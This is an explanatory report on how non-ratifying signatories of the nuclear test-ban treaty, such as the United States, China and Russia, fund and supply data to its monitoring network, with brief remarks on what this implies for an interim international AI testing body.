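# How states that have not ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty take part in its monitoring, and what this implies for an interim AI body

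## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civil, anywhere. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. Thirty years later, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, but it is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires are not among the 179.

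The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is already running. A preparatory commission in Vienna has spent almost three decades building this worldwide system of stations, which monitor for signs of nuclear explosions. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, but both belong to the commission, contribute to its budget and host some of its stations. The network is an unusual working example of states taking part in monitoring without having agreed to be bound. An international body set up to test advanced AI might well begin with its most important members also unwilling to accept binding rules.

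### The ban and the entry-into-force rule

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. The 1996 treaty also covers underground tests. Under Article I, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's.

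The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion or set a minimum size below which one would be allowed. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball says that the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Diplomats call this a "zero-yield" ban. Experiments on nuclear material that do not produce such a reaction remain lawful, as do tests of missiles and other delivery systems.

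The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the test-ban treaty, works by consensus, but its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without reaching it. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the treaty then went to the General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote and did so on 10 September. It opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Clinton signed for the United States with the pen that John F. Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty.

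By signing the treaty, a government shows that it supports the text and means to take it further, but a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Article XII leaves each signatory to ratify through its own constitutional process. In the United States, this requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The United States has been a signatory for thirty years, but the Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, and has not voted on it since.

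Most of the world has ratified the treaty, but under Article XIV it enters into force only 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have done so. The drafters chose states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. The list was meant to cover every state with the technical base for a nuclear weapon, and it gives each of the 44 an indefinite veto over the treaty's entry into force.

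Thirty-five of them have ratified. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, list the nine that have not:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty (Russia had also ratified it, and revoked its ratification in 2023)
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have never signed

A few smaller states have also signed without ratifying, but they are not on the Annex 2 list, so the treaty can enter into force without them. On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify. Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna staff, welcomed the step in CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but the number of Annex 2 states that had not ratified stayed at nine.

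The treaty offers no way around this. Article XIV lets the ratifying states hold regular conferences on how to speed up entry into force, the fourteenth of which met in New York in September 2025, but these conferences can only urge the holdouts to act. The ratifying states also can't shorten the list by amending the treaty, because Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force. Until the last of the nine ratifies, the ban in Article I does not bind any state as treaty law, including the 179 that have ratified.

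In the meantime, states refrain from testing mostly as a matter of policy. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have kept voluntary moratoria since the 1990s. India and Pakistan have done the same since their 1998 tests. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017 and announced a moratorium in 2018.

### The Commission and its stations

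The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, less than two months after the first signatures. It publishes as CTBTO, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization itself will exist only once the treaty is in force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes two main tasks: to have the verification system ready when the treaty takes effect, and to promote signature and ratification to bring the treaty into force. All signatories, including those that have not ratified, sit in the Commission's plenary body, which sets policy. The Provisional Technical Secretariat, an international staff that started work in March 1997, does the technical and administrative work.

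The Commission built the network so early because Article IV of the treaty requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. To meet that requirement, it had to install stations, connect them and run them long enough to find the faults. Nobody in 1996 could be sure how long this provisional operation would last, and the longer the nine states have waited, the more it has come to resemble a permanent service.

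The complete International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It uses four technologies. Three of them record waves, and the fourth looks for radioactive material:

| Technology | What the stations pick up | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground | 120 | 110 |
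| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

The Commission certifies stations that it finds meet its technical specifications. Of the 28 stations still uncertified at the end of 2025, eight were complete and awaiting certification, two were under construction, five were in contract talks, and work on the other 13 had not started. Progress is now slow, and the Commission certified only one new station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. Official statements sometimes give a total of 307 certified facilities, which includes 14 of the laboratories that analyse samples from the radionuclide stations.

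These figures describe what the Commission has built, but a certified station may still send no data on a given day. Equipment fails, and much of it is old. The Commission has extended the life of major components to put off replacing them, and it acknowledges that it cannot keep doing so. In 2025 the Secretariat carried out maintenance or gave technical support at more than 130 stations. It also dealt with what the *Annual Report* calls "long running data availability problems" at several of them.

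Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can detect and locate an event quickly, but a mining blast or a small earthquake can look much like a small nuclear test. Certain radioactive particles and noble gases, such as isotopes of xenon, can show that an explosion was nuclear, but they may take days to reach a station, and a well-sealed underground test may release very little. Noble gases escape through rock more easily than particles do, so 40 of the radionuclide stations are also due to have equipment for detecting them. By the end of 2025 the Commission had installed 32 of these systems and certified 26.

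### From the station to the national data centre

If a state sets off a nuclear device deep underground, the shock travels outwards as seismic waves and reaches the stations at different times. Primary stations send their recordings continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna over the Global Communications Infrastructure. Auxiliary stations send data when the centre requests it, usually to refine the location of an event the primary stations have already detected.

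Computers at the centre match the signals from different stations, calculate where and when each event happened and how large it was, and produce lists of events. Analysts then review and correct the lists and issue a bulletin. Radionuclide monitoring is slower. Each station draws air through a filter or a gas-sampling system and measures what it has caught. If the result is unusual, the centre can run weather models backwards to estimate where the air came from.

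The results go to national data centres, the offices that signatories designate to receive them. These offices can obtain the stations' recordings as well as the bulletins, so a government with enough expertise can repeat the analysis itself rather than rely on the staff in Vienna. Many governments lack that expertise, and the Commission runs a programme, National Data Centres for All, to give every signatory the means to use the data. Two new national centres opened under the programme in 2025.

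The International Data Centre can report an event's features, but the treaty also leaves the final judgement on whether it was a nuclear test to states. This has probably made the system easier to join, because a state that sends data to Vienna does not give the Secretariat the power to rule that it or its allies conducted a test.

The network has worked well in clear cases. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although North Korea is neither a party to the treaty nor a member of the Commission. Kimball considers the network more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected.

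### What has to wait for entry into force

The treaty provides for four kinds of verification: the monitoring system, consultation and clarification between states, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures such as advance notice of large chemical explosions. Only the monitoring system runs at close to full scale today. In their declaration of September 2025, the ratifying states and other signatories welcomed the sending of its data to Vienna "on a testing and provisional operational basis", but added that the whole system could be used for verification only once the treaty enters into force.

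The most important element still missing is the on-site inspection. Under the treaty, a party that suspected a secret test could request one, and the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected states parties, would act on the request. Inspectors could then search the area for physical evidence that distant sensors cannot supply. None of this is possible now, because there is no Executive Council to receive a request and no state is currently obliged to let inspectors in. The Commission develops equipment and trains inspectors, but it can rehearse inspections only in states that agree to host them. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first of its kind since 2014.

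Provisional operation also lacks the formal consultation procedure, by which one party could require another to explain a suspicious event, and the means of enforcement in Article V. Once the treaty is in force, the conference of all the parties will be able to suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and bring a case to the United Nations. The present Commission has none of those powers. Provisional operation supplies evidence about what happened, but most of the procedures for acting on doubtful evidence are not yet in effect.

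### The politics of testing in 2025 and 2026

For most of its history, this arrangement rested on a widespread expectation that the major powers would not test anyway. That expectation weakened on 30 October 2025, when President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion in 1992.

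It was not clear what Trump meant. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "system tests" and not nuclear explosions. Jackie Cabasso of the Western States Legal Foundation, quoted in IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025), pointed out that the department Trump named handles missile tests, while the Energy Department prepares for explosive tests. But Trump also claimed in a television interview that Russia and China were secretly testing underground, which suggested he meant explosions. President Vladimir Putin responded by ordering officials to draft proposals for a possible Russian test. In Congress, Representative Dina Titus and Senator Ed Markey introduced bills to block a resumption of testing.

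Soon afterwards, in November 2025, the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution calling for the treaty's entry into force. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, considers this resolution each year. The United States had supported it in some years and abstained during Trump's first term. This time 168 states voted in favour, and India, Mauritius and Syria abstained. China, Russia, Israel and Pakistan voted in favour although they are among the nine holdouts, so a yes vote does not mean that a state is about to ratify. The United States explained that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for the treaty's entry into force.

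That statement was about ratification, and support for the monitoring network may be more durable. Writing before the NPT's 2026 review conference, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira doubted that the parties could agree even to reaffirm the importance of the test-ban treaty's entry into force, but thought the parties might still endorse the Commission's work on building and maintaining the stations.

In February 2026, US officials alleged that China had conducted a small nuclear test in June 2020. China denies this, and as of October nobody had independently confirmed it. On 31 August, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the General Assembly that any resumption of nuclear testing risked "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

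American actions since then have been more cautious than Trump's post. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the explosion was meant to improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China to exchange visits to nuclear sites. On 9 October Kimball said the nuclear powers should agree on voluntary transparency measures at their former test sites, since they cannot yet call for inspections under the treaty.

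## What a state that has signed but not ratified is obliged to do

The test-ban treaty does not yet bind any state, so any obligation the United States, China or Russia has to the monitoring network must have another basis. By signing, these states became members of the Commission and took on a share of its costs. There is also a strong legal argument that a signatory must not carry out a nuclear test. It is much less clear whether a signatory must send data from the stations on its territory, and the answer probably differs between host states.

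### Membership and money

The signatories settled the Commission's membership and funding in CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), numbered CTBT/MSS/RES/1. Paragraph 4 is the basis for giving every signatory a seat, whether or not it has ratified the treaty.

The clearest obligation is in paragraph 5, which requires all signatories to pay the Commission's costs each year, in shares based on the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget. These costs include running the stations and the data centre as well as the Secretariat. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request for payment loses its vote until it pays, unless the Commission accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control. The United States has lost its vote under this rule. As written, the rule is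 stricter than the one in the treaty, under which a member will lose its vote only once it owes two full years' contributions.

Losing the right to vote is not a heavy penalty, though, because the Commission is supposed to take all its decisions by consensus and votes only if another 24 hours of negotiation fail. The resolution provides no other penalty for non-payment, and a member in arrears keeps its seat.

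The resolution commits signatories to much less on stations. Paragraph 14 makes the Commission responsible for supervising the network's development, testing and "provisional operation as necessary", and CTBTO (2025) still lists provisional operation among the Commission's tasks. The Secretariat is to negotiate agreements with the states that will host stations, but none of the resolution's 22 paragraphs obliges a host to sign one or to send data.

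### The duty not to defeat a signed treaty

Another obligation comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties are made and applied. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

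The United States, France and Israel are not parties to the Vienna Convention. Article 18 can still apply to them if it reflects customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. In *The (Il?)legality of Nuclear Weapons Tests Under International Law*, Rietiker (2017) considers the article's customary status well recognised.

In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, is less sure that the argument works for the United States. Carlson notes that the State Department accepts "many" of the Convention's provisions as customary law without specifying which. In 2016 a former senior US official told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Article 18 was one reason the Senate had never approved the Convention. If a president's signature can create obligations, the Senate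 loses some of its power to decide which treaties bind the country.

If Article 18 applies, its meaning for nuclear testing is fairly clear. The five nuclear-weapon states declared jointly in September 2016 that a nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty. Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, also writes that all signatories have a legal duty to respect the treaty's central purpose. However, the Obama administration made the 2016 declaration for the United States, and Carlson warns that its successor might not share that view. India, Pakistan and North Korea have no such duty because they never signed.

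Lawyers also disagree about how long the duty lasts. Rietiker concludes that the delay in entry into force is already undue. States such as France, Russia and the United Kingdom may have ratified in the legitimate expectation that the United States and China would follow, and arms control treaties depend heavily on such reciprocity. Carlson argues that a delay is undue if it frustrates the treaty's purpose, not merely because it is long. The test moratoria and the working monitoring network suggest that this delay does not frustrate it.

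If Rietiker is right, states that ratified may now be freer to test than states that only signed, because the exception for undue delay applies only to ratifiers. But a state that has only signed can end its duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States has come close to doing so. The first Trump administration announced in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it would not seek ratification, and in November 2025 the United States told the UN that it was not "currently" pursuing it. These statements probably do not amount to a clear decision never to join, because a later administration could still go back to the Senate. In the 2018 review, the administration also promised to keep supporting the Commission, the stations and the data centre.

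Article 18 is a much weaker basis for a duty to send data, because it only requires states to refrain from certain acts. A host that switched off a station would make a test harder to detect, but it could switch the station back on, and it would not have carried out a test itself.

### Provisional operation, provisional application and political pledges

Provisional application is a legal commitment by states to treat all or part of a treaty as binding before it enters into force, unlike provisional operation, which is the Commission's practical work of running the network early. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) treats the two articles as separate mechanisms for covering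 the period before entry into force. Provisional application can last for several decades, as it did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, which never entered into force.

In *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008) accept that the treaty's monitoring network could be described as a part of the treaty that states already apply provisionally, because they gave the Commission so much power to build it.

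But Aust and colleagues, a group of lawyers, diplomats and verification experts, doubt that the ratifying states could go much further alone. The network's assets belong to a Commission that includes the United States and China, which would be unlikely to let a smaller group take them over. If the ratifiers wanted early on-site inspections, they would need a second organisation to carry them out, and Russia would probably refuse inspections while the United States and China stayed outside.

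Carlson suggests a narrower option, in which willing states would provisionally apply only Article I, the ban itself. This would make these states' moratoriums on testing legally binding, but it would not oblige them to send data.

A test moratorium on its own is a political pledge, which a government can end when its policy changes. In their 2016 declaration, the five nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their moratoria but stressed that these did not have the permanent legal effect of a treaty in force.

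Later that month, on 23 September 2016, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2310. The Council encouraged all states hosting stations to send data to Vienna "on a testing and provisional basis", as Carlson reports, and recognised that the network contributes to regional stability even without the treaty in force. The word "encouraged" makes this a request, although the Council can bind every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Carlson treats a Chapter VII resolution banning all tests as a separate idea that the permanent members might well not support. Rietiker concludes that the Council did not declare nuclear tests illegal in the resolution.

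### Agreements with host states and operators

The most specific commitments are in facility agreements, which the Commission negotiates with each host state. The treaty leaves ownership and operation of the stations to their hosts but places the network under the Secretariat's authority, so the two sides must agree on how this works in practice. The agreements cover visits by staff from Vienna, access to the station, physical security and the reporting of faults. They also exempt the Commission from taxes and customs duties, which matters because it ships so much equipment, with 350 shipments delivered to 63 host countries in 2025.

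According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, a host state also undertakes to test, operate and maintain the station and to transmit its data to Vienna. These commitments cover the period before the treaty enters into force. Facility agreements therefore come closer than any other document in the arrangement to creating a legal duty to send data, but they apply only to the states that have them.

CTBTO reports that by the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed a facility agreement or arrangement, and 42 of these were in force. Those 42 states host about 55% of the network's facilities. Aust and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the Commission had concluded agreements with more than 90% of the signatories that host stations, but the Commission's list of agreements and their dates shows far fewer, even now.

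Russia is one of the 42. It signed its agreement in March 2005, which entered into force on 27 December 2006. The Commission still lists the agreement as in force, although Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023. The United States and China are not among the 50. The list shows no signature for either, and CTBTO's *Country Profiles* describes China's agreement as still "to be concluded". Egypt and Iran have not signed one either.

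States that have ratified the treaty can have these gaps too. Germany, Japan and Sweden have all ratified it and have no facility agreement on the list. A state can also accept detailed legal duties for its stations without ratifying the treaty. Israel has never ratified it, but signed a facility agreement in 2004 that has been in force since 2014.

The Commission also contracts with station operators, the institutes or agencies that run stations from day to day. Once it has certified a station, it pays the operator under a post-certification contract to keep the station running and send its data. The contract gives the operator a duty and a financial reason to perform it. It does not necessarily bind the government, which could presumably order the operator to stop without breaking any promise of its own. This distinction matters less where the operator is a government agency.

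### Must a host state send data before entry into force?

Once the treaty is in force, Article IV, as published by CTBTO, will require each "State Party" to provide data from its stations in the network. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, which sets out the technical details, requires primary seismic stations to transmit "uninterrupted data" online and data from auxiliary stations to be immediately available whenever the data centre requests them.

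There are no states parties in this sense yet. The protocol also allows for the possibility that some hosts might remain outside the treaty. Paragraph 4 covers any "State Party or other State" that hosts stations, and the next paragraph leaves the terms of cooperation to agreements or arrangements with each host. A host that had not ratified would therefore owe the network what it had separately agreed to provide.

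The best argument for an earlier duty starts from Article IV, which requires the verification system to be able to do its job when the treaty enters into force. Some members of the Commission have questioned whether preparing for this should include routine data sharing. Carlson considers their reading "unduly narrow". The data centre and national experts need practice with many kinds of natural and man-made events, which requires data from as many stations as possible.

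This is a good argument that the Commission should collect data routinely and that its mandate allows it to. It does not show that every host has to supply the data. Carlson goes further, arguing that the members showed an intention to take on binding obligations by agreeing on the preparations and then funding them for more than 20 years. But agreeing to build and fund a network does not obviously commit a state to supplying data without interruption, and at least one major host has said openly that it made no such commitment.

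That host is Russia, where several radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in August 2019 after an explosion at a missile test site. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that handing over data from national stations was "entirely voluntary for any country". When ABC News put this to the Commission, a spokesperson agreed that data sharing was "not binding", in part because the treaty could not yet be fully implemented (Finnegan 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

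The Commission's concession was surprising, because by 2019 Russia had ratified the treaty and its facility agreement had been in force for more than 12 years. That agreement may allow Russia to stop transmitting. Or the spokesperson may have been thinking only of the treaty, or may have wanted to avoid a legal dispute while the Commission was trying to get the stations transmitting again. The Commission's general description of facility agreements does not establish whether Russia may stop, because that depends on the wording of Russia's own agreement.

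Even Russia's critics did not base their case on a breach of law. Arms Control Association's *Countries Urge Entry into Force of Nuclear Test Ban at UNGA* quotes a statement from that year in which more than 40 experts and former officials called it "irresponsible" to withhold data before entry into force, whatever the reason.

Since 2019, Russian officials have said they intend to keep sharing data. In October 2023, when Russia was about to revoke its ratification, Ryabkov said it would continue to share its data and receive other countries' data, according to TASS's *Moratorium on nuclear tests remains*. In August 2024, the head of the Defence Ministry's monitoring service said that Russia "fully complies with all the obligations it had undertaken", according to TASS's *Russia to boost its contribution into nuclear test monitoring*. The word "obligations" is hard to reconcile with data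 sharing being wholly voluntary, unless the official meant only the duty to build and maintain stations.

Aust and colleagues reported in 2008 that China and some other members would not provide all their possibly sensitive data before entry into force, because they did not want other states to have all the advantages of the network without committing themselves to the treaty. The Commission later negotiated with China over this, and CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers* describes an agreement to go ahead with sending Chinese data to Vienna, reached during a visit by Lassina Zerbo, then the head of the Secretariat. The need for an agreement suggests that China was not already obliged to send the data.

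The Commission does have one formal requirement for every host, which is that a station can join the network only when it meets the technical requirements and submits reliable data (CTBTO, 2023). A government that wants its station certified must therefore let it transmit, but this condition doesn't by itself oblige the government to let it keep transmitting after certification.

Signing the treaty alone does not seem to oblige a state to provide data. A state that hosts a monitoring station and has a facility agreement in force probably must provide them, depending on the agreement's wording. The United States and China have no such agreement, so data from their stations reach Vienna by the two states' own choice or under contracts with the station operators.

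| What a non-ratifying signatory might do | Status before entry into force | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay its assessed share of the budget | Owed | 1996 resolution |
| Refrain from nuclear tests | Probably owed, but disputed for the United States | Article 18 |
| Maintain a test moratorium | Voluntary | Political pledge |
| Sign a facility agreement | Voluntary | Negotiation with the Commission |
| Send data with a facility agreement in force (Russia, Israel) | Disputed, probably owed | The agreement's wording |
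| Send data without a facility agreement (United States, China) | Voluntary for the state | Resolution 2310 encourages it; operators may have contracts |
| Accept an on-site inspection | Not owed | Available only after entry into force |

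## How non-ratifying states pay for the monitoring

The Commission charges the United States and China the most, though neither has ratified the treaty. It bases its charges on the UN scale, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so together they owe more than two-fifths of the money for the monitoring network.

China, Russia, Egypt and Israel paid their 2025 dues in full, while the United States paid only part of its dues. Over the past 25 years, the United States has at times refused to pay for work it opposed and run up a large debt, and at other times given tens of millions of dollars more than it owed.

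### Dues and gifts

An assessed contribution is a bill for a fixed share of the budget, set mainly by the size of a country's economy. For 2025 the United States owed about $31 million, while a state on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001% owed about $1,400. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, calls these dues "a legally binding obligation of membership" in *Canada's assessed contribution to CTBTO Vienna International Centre*, a public record of its 2026 payment. Canada has ratified the treaty, but states that have only signed owe their dues on the same basis.

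Dues go into a common budget, and the Commission gives members no right to choose which parts they pay for. A member can still influence how the money is spent by pressing for its priorities when the members set the budget. It can also pay only for the activities it supports, but the Commission then counts the unpaid amount as a debt.

Members can also decide how the Commission uses money it would otherwise return to them. The Commission had a $26.1 million cash surplus from its 2022–2023 budget period. According to CTBTO, the signatories gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, of which $9.9 million went to maintaining the monitoring stations and most of the rest to training and equipment for member states.

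The donor of a voluntary contribution chooses its purpose from the start. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes one that paid a mapping-data expert for 18 months and paid to ship inspection equipment to a field exercise. The European Union has given a large grant for several projects, including support for auxiliary seismic stations and national data centres. Some donors lend staff to the Secretariat at no charge.

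Gifts come on top of dues, so a state can donate to the Commission while still owing it dues. The United States may have done both in 2025. CTBTO names 13 states that gave money, equipment or services that year, and the United States is the only one that has not ratified the treaty. China and Russia, which paid their dues in full, are not among the 13.

Robert Floyd, the head of the Secretariat, calls voluntary support "increasingly critical". The members froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure of $139.3 million, which will buy less as prices rise. Voluntary support can fill some of the gap, but a donor can stop giving when a project ends or its government changes, so the Commission can't easily rely on it to plan decades of station maintenance.

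### The US record since 2001

The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty and did not intend to ask the Senate to vote on it again. In 2001 it decided to keep paying for the monitoring system but to stop paying for preparations for on-site inspections. This made sense from its point of view, because the stations were already producing data that the United States could use, whereas nobody could carry out an inspection until the treaty entered into force.

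However, signatories owe their share of all the Commission's costs. By 2007 the United States owed $38 million, more than a full year of its dues even at today's rates, and it lost its vote. Preparing for inspections was a small part of the Commission's budget, so its refusal to fund that work probably explains only a small part of the debt. The United States must also have fallen behind on payments for work it said it supported. Losing the vote did it little harm, because it could still take part in seeking consensus, including on the budget.

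The Obama administration supported the treaty and hoped to win Senate approval for it. In 2011 it offered the Commission $8.9 million in kind (equipment, services and expertise instead of cash) to improve the verification system. It then offered up to $25.5 million to rebuild HA04, a hydroacoustic station in the Crozet Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean. Stations of this type are among the most expensive in the network because they need underwater microphones and long seabed cables. The Commission certified HA04 in 2017, which completed the hydroacoustic part of the network.

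The two gifts totaled up to $34.4 million, almost as much as the United States had owed in 2007. Although it had not ratified the treaty, the United States had offered to pay for a station on the territory of France, which had ratified in 1998. It could do so without the Senate's consent to the treaty, but Congress still had to provide the money.

Congress became more restrictive about funding in 2016, when the Obama administration sought the Security Council resolution supporting the test ban and the monitoring network. Many Republican senators saw this as a way round the Senate's 1999 rejection of the treaty. Since then Congress has allowed US contributions to be used only for the International Monitoring System.

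Thomas DiNanno, a critic of the Commission, puts the US payment at $29 million a year in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*. He was a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, during the Biden administration, and became under secretary of state for arms control in Trump's second term. He writes that Democrats in Congress and arms control groups wanted the money to cover staff salaries, contracts and computer systems as well, but that "a few stalwarts" insisted on paying only for the monitoring system and not for overheads in Vienna.

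The limit now covers more than the Bush administration's refusal did, since it also rules out general running costs, but it may have less practical effect than its supporters hope. The monitoring system almost certainly costs much more than the 22% of the budget that the United States owes. The Commission could therefore assign every American dollar to the stations and use other members' dues for salaries and inspection work, without changing what it spends on each.

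The amount that Congress and the administration make available probably matters more. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* reproduces the White House budget office's instructions for releasing money that Congress has approved. One of these sets aside $27 million for a line called "CTBT International Monitoring System". If the United States had only that amount for its 2025 dues, it would have fallen about $3.6 million short.

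Another set of instructions for the same account, also on OpenOMB, has no line for the monitoring system. The omission is weak evidence that the administration has cancelled the contribution, because each set covers particular funds from particular years and the money could be elsewhere. The Commission's records are better evidence.

### Who has paid for 2025 and 2026

The Commission publishes lists of the signatories that have paid each year's dues in full or in part, without the amounts, and updates them at least once a week. The table covers the six Annex 2 states that have signed the treaty but are not bound by it. It combines the end-of-year list in CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) with the list for 23 August 2026 in CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026).

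| State | 2025 dues, at 31 December 2025 | 2026 dues, at 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| Egypt | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Iran | No payment listed | No payment listed |
| Israel | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Russia | Paid in full | Paid in part |
| United States | Paid in part | No payment listed |

Israel was one of the quickest payers in 2026, with CTBTO listing it as fully paid on 8 February. Egypt was not on that list, but CTBTO had added it by 26 July. Egypt has so far declined to sign a facility agreement, so a government that pays in full does not necessarily accept other commitments to the network.

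Russia's payment is more surprising, because it revoked its ratification in 2023 and still paid its 2025 dues in full. It still owed them because it remained a signatory. Paying was also cheap, since Russia's share is about 2%, or roughly $3 million, while China pays about ten times as much. By paying, Russia keeps its vote and shows that it still takes part.

China and Russia may well complete their 2026 payments by the end of the year. The August list does not show that the United States has refused to pay, because it has for decades paid many of its international dues late in the calendar year, after its fiscal year starts on 1 October. The United States had made only a partial payment for 2025 by 31 December, which is more worrying because it had had the whole year to pay.

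Iran appears on neither list for either year. It may be unwilling to pay, but sanctions can also make it hard for Iran to transfer money abroad. In 2022 Iran regained its vote in the UN General Assembly only after South Korea used frozen Iranian funds to pay Iran's overdue UN dues. Iran could cite the sanctions when asking the Commission to let it keep its vote there.

Ratification does not guarantee payment. Of the 35 Annex 2 states that have ratified, 29 paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of the year. Mexico and Peru paid in part, and Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not listed as having paid in full or in part. Four of the six non-ratifying signatories paid in full. That is a slightly lower proportion, but six states are too few to show that not ratifying makes a state less likely to pay. The United States differs from the other states in the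 size of its dues.

Of the 187 states that were signatories at the time, 104 had paid their 2025 dues in full, 20 had paid in part and 63 had paid nothing. Many of the 63 are small or poor countries that owe very little. As of 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27 had paid in part.

These lists do not show which states have lost their vote, but the 365-day limit for paying the 2025 dues has now passed. The United States and Iran should each have lost their vote again, unless they have since paid the balance or the Commission has accepted an excuse. The 2026 lists do not show whether this happened, because they cover only the 2026 dues.

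### How much the United States paid for 2025

The Commission's figures imply a minimum for what the United States paid. The Commission collects dues in two currencies to reduce its exposure to exchange rates, so its 2025 budget had a dollar part of $81.5 million and a euro part of €57.8 million. By the end of the year it had collected 84.3% of the dollar part and 83.5% of the euro part, leaving 15.7% and 16.5% unpaid.

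Schaefer (2026) testified to a House subcommittee that the US share of the UN's regular budget is 22%, and DiNanno uses roughly the same figure when discussing the Commission. The exact US share of the Commission's budget may be slightly higher, because a few UN members, including India, have not signed the treaty and the signatories have to cover their shares.

The United States left unpaid at most the entire shortfall in dues, so it paid at least its own dues minus that shortfall. The total column uses the budget's own exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

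| 2025 dues, in millions | Dollar part | Euro part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $81.5 | €57.8 | 139.3 |
| Unpaid by all signatories | $12.8 | €9.5 | 22.3 |
| US dues, at 22% | $17.9 | €12.7 | 30.6 |
| Least the United States can have paid | $5.1 | €3.2 | 8.3 |

So the United States paid at least 8.3 million, or about 27% of what it owed. This assumes that the Commission billed members for the whole budget. If the US share were 22.5%, the minimum would rise to about 9 million. A euro was worth more than a dollar throughout 2025, so these totals would be somewhat higher in dollars.

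The United States must have paid more than this minimum, because other states also owed money, but probably not much more. The largest contributor among the other states that had not paid in full is Mexico, whose share of the UN budget is little more than 1%. Nearly all the other big contributors, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, had paid in full. The United States therefore probably owed most of the missing 22.3 million. China paid its full share of about 28 million, which probably made it the Commission's largest source of dues in 2025.

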